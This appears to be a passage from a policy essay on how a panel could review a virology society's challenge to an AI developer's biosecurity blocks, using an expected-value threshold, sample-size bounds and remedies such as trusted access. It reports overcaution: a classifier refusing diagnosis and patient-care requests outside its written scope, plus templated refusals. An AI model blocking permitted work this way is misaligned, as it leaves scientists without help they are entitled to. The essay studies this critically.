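The developer replies that a single harmful request could outweigh all the harmless ones. Let q be the chance that answering a request enables a catastrophe, H the harm the catastrophe would do, and B the benefit of a legitimate answer. An answer brings the benefit with probability 1 − q and the harm with probability q, so on average it is worth (1 − q)B − qH. A block is worth zero. Blocking is therefore the better choice when qH is greater than (1 − q)B, which simplifies to:

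q > B / (B + H)

If an answer is worth $100 to a virologist and a catastrophe would cost $10 billion, blocking the answer is worthwhile when the chance that it would lead to a catastrophe is higher than about 1 in 100 million.

The society cannot show from its 400 files that the proportion of all requests that are harmful, q, is below 1 in 100 million. A random sample of n requests would contain no harmful ones with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. Reviewers who find nothing harmful in n files can therefore be 95% confident only that q is below about 3/n. For 400 files, that limit is about 1 in 133, which is 750,000 times too high.

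To show that fewer than 1 in 100 million files were harmful, the reviewers would need to read 300 million files without finding a harmful one. At five minutes a file, that would take 12,500 people a year. They would also have to recognise harmful requests, and Anthropic's investigators could not determine the scientists' intentions in the five cases they published. Even the scientists may not know what their work is for. Anthropic cites the Soviet biological weapons programme Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought their work was basic or defensive.

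The required number of files changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Benefit of an answer (B) | Harm of a catastrophe (H) | Blocking pays if q is above | Files needed, with none harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $10 billion | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |
| $10,000 | $10 billion | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| $1 | $10 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 30 billion |
| $100 | $1 trillion | 1 in 10 billion | 30 billion |
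| $100 | $10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

Because H is so much larger than B, the threshold is almost exactly B divided by H. An answer might be worth $10,000 if it saved a laboratory weeks of work, but only $1 if the fallback model answered nearly as well. The last row could represent a toxicology question whose misuse might kill one person. Its threshold is 1,000 times higher than the first row's, so toxicologists should find it easier to win a challenge than virologists who study epidemic diseases.

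If 60 of the 400 files concern diagnosis or patient care, which the developer's own rules allow, the society can still prove, without estimating q, that the classifier exceeded its written scope in those cases. The 60 files don't show how often this happens, because members chose which requests to send, but they justify an outside test.

The files could also show that trusted access would reduce the danger. Perhaps 350 of the requests came from laboratories whose identity and biosafety approval the developer could check. Suppose q is 1 in 10 million for the general public, ten times the threshold. If vetting kept out 99% of attackers and admitted all legitimate virologists, q would fall to about 1 in a billion for approved users, a tenth of the threshold. The developer should then give the society's members access while continuing to block the public.

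### Objections to the calculation

The society could object that this reasoning would justify blocking almost anything, even photosynthesis, since nobody has 300 million clean files on that either. People are confident that photosynthesis is safe because they can't see how an answer would help an attacker, not because they have counted requests. The panel should judge virology the same way, by asking the developer to explain, step by step, how an answer could contribute to an attack.

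People also have little intuition for a chance of 1 in 100 million, so the panel might do better to consider the risk over a whole year. If the public asked 10 million dual-use virology questions a year, a risk of 1 in 100 million per answer would mean about one catastrophe every ten years. A developer that defends its block with these figures is claiming that the true risk is at least that high. The panel can ask whether the developer's experts believe this, and on what basis.

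Most people who asked for help with a weapon would fail to make one, so only some harmful requests would lead to a catastrophe. If only one in 1,000 did, 300,000 clean files would be enough. It is fair to correct the bound this way, but the figure of one in 1,000 would have to come from an expert's judgement, because the files contain no evidence for it.

The estimate of the benefits may also be too low. An answer to a virologist's question might contribute to a vaccine that stops an outbreak. If one answer in 100 million averted a $10 billion disaster, that alone would add $100 to B and double the threshold. The society couldn't prove this figure, but neither could the developer prove its estimate of q.

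Finally, some people will reject weighing researchers' time against lives in dollars, or will want to pay extra to avoid the worst outcomes. Either position is reasonable and lowers the threshold. The calculation cannot settle how cautious to be, but using it requires each side to state the numbers behind its position.

### What the panel could order

The remedy should fit both the type of restriction and what the scientists have proved.

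| What the challenge shows | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A classifier blocks requests outside its written scope | A narrower classifier |
| A block makes sense for the public but not for identifiable scientists | Trusted access |
| The developer has not explained the rule | Published reasons, with a deadline |
| The model lacks the knowledge or has learned to refuse | Reconsideration at the next training run |

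For the society's 60 files on diagnosis and patient care, the natural remedy is a narrower classifier. Some evidence suggests that this need not weaken protection. Between May and July 2026, the share of BioTIER's high-risk requests that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while the share of harmless questions it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. Google was tightening its safeguards, whereas the society wants looser ones, but the result shows that a developer can change one of these rates without much effect on the other.

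The panel should not rely on a single test of compliance. Over roughly the same weeks, GPT-5.5's refusals of high-risk requests fell by 15 percentage points, with no change in the model's name to warn users.

The developer could also send flagged requests to a slower second check before handing them to the fallback model. When Wintermute and colleagues asked systems to judge whether a task was safe instead of carrying it out, GPT-5.5 and Grok rejected 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% before. This is a small gain from a small sample, so the panel should suggest a second check but not require it.

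Trusted access suits the society's dual-use questions. OpenAI's *Trusted access for life sciences* explains that the information applicants provide helps the company tell credible, well-governed users from people without a legitimate scientific need. In terms of the calculation, OpenAI is trying to lower q. Marshall and colleagues also recommend dual-use access for verified scientists with institutional oversight, but they warn that users may share credentials or fake an identity, and that verifying identity does not reveal intent. If many approved accounts ended up with strangers, the 99% in the example would be far too optimistic.

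A panel could tell the developer to open its programme to a type of applicant it had excluded, such as laboratories outside the United States. During a long challenge, the panel could also ask for temporary access for members who had already passed the developer's checks. The general block would stay in place, so a mistake would expose fewer people to risk.

Published reasons would help a scientific society even if it lost its challenge. In RefusalBench, 99.8% of Anthropic's outright refusals fell under the same general category, safety policy. Weidener and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the refusals were standard messages rather than the result of reasoning about each case. The panel could require more specific notices. If the developer missed the deadline for giving its reasons, the restriction could lapse unless the panel had found evidence of serious danger.

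If the developer has used data filtering, unlearning or trained refusals, the panel could not realistically order it to restore the knowledge at once. The panel could instead require the developer to reconsider the restriction before it finalizes the data for its next training run, and to publish its decision. Marshall and colleagues propose removing only the catastrophe group from training data, so the panel could use their classification, like the Biosecurity Data Levels, to judge whether a filter was too broad.

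### Government orders and open models

A panel could not tell a developer to disobey the law. If the government ordered a block, as it effectively did in June with its export controls, the scientists would have to take their case to the government or the courts. The panel could still require the developer to state, as far as the law allowed, which parts of the restriction the order covered.

A developer may go further than a government order requires, or keep a restriction after the order ends. Anthropic's stricter cybersecurity classifier, for example, outlasted the export controls, and a panel could have reviewed it once they ended. A panel should also require developers to defend informal pressure from officials as a reason for a restriction. Otherwise, a company could end any challenge by mentioning a phone call from an official.

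Open-weight models limit what a field would gain by winning a challenge, and they complicate the argument about risk. In the BioTIER benchmark, the open-weight model that refused most often refused 47% of the high-risk requests, and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398. The benchmark did not check whether answers were correct, so some may have been useless to an attacker. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts open-weight models about four months behind closed ones in capability, and concludes that strict safeguards offer little practical security if capable, permissive alternatives are freely available.

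The virology society would argue that a block on Fable 5 prevents very little if an attacker can download another model. But its members can download that model too, so they also lose less from the block. If open models reduced both the extra risk and the extra benefit of an answer from Fable 5 by 90%, the balance between them would barely change. The argument helps the society only if the alternatives are better substitutes for attackers than for virologists, which might be true if, for example, hospital rules kept its members from using a foreign model. It helps the developer if an attacker particularly needs the few abilities that only the newest model has.

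A panel can take account of how quickly open models improve, though it cannot change a model that people have already downloaded. If open models remain four months behind closed ones, whatever a new closed model can do in November will be available in an open one by the following March, and the society should be able to ask for a new decision then.
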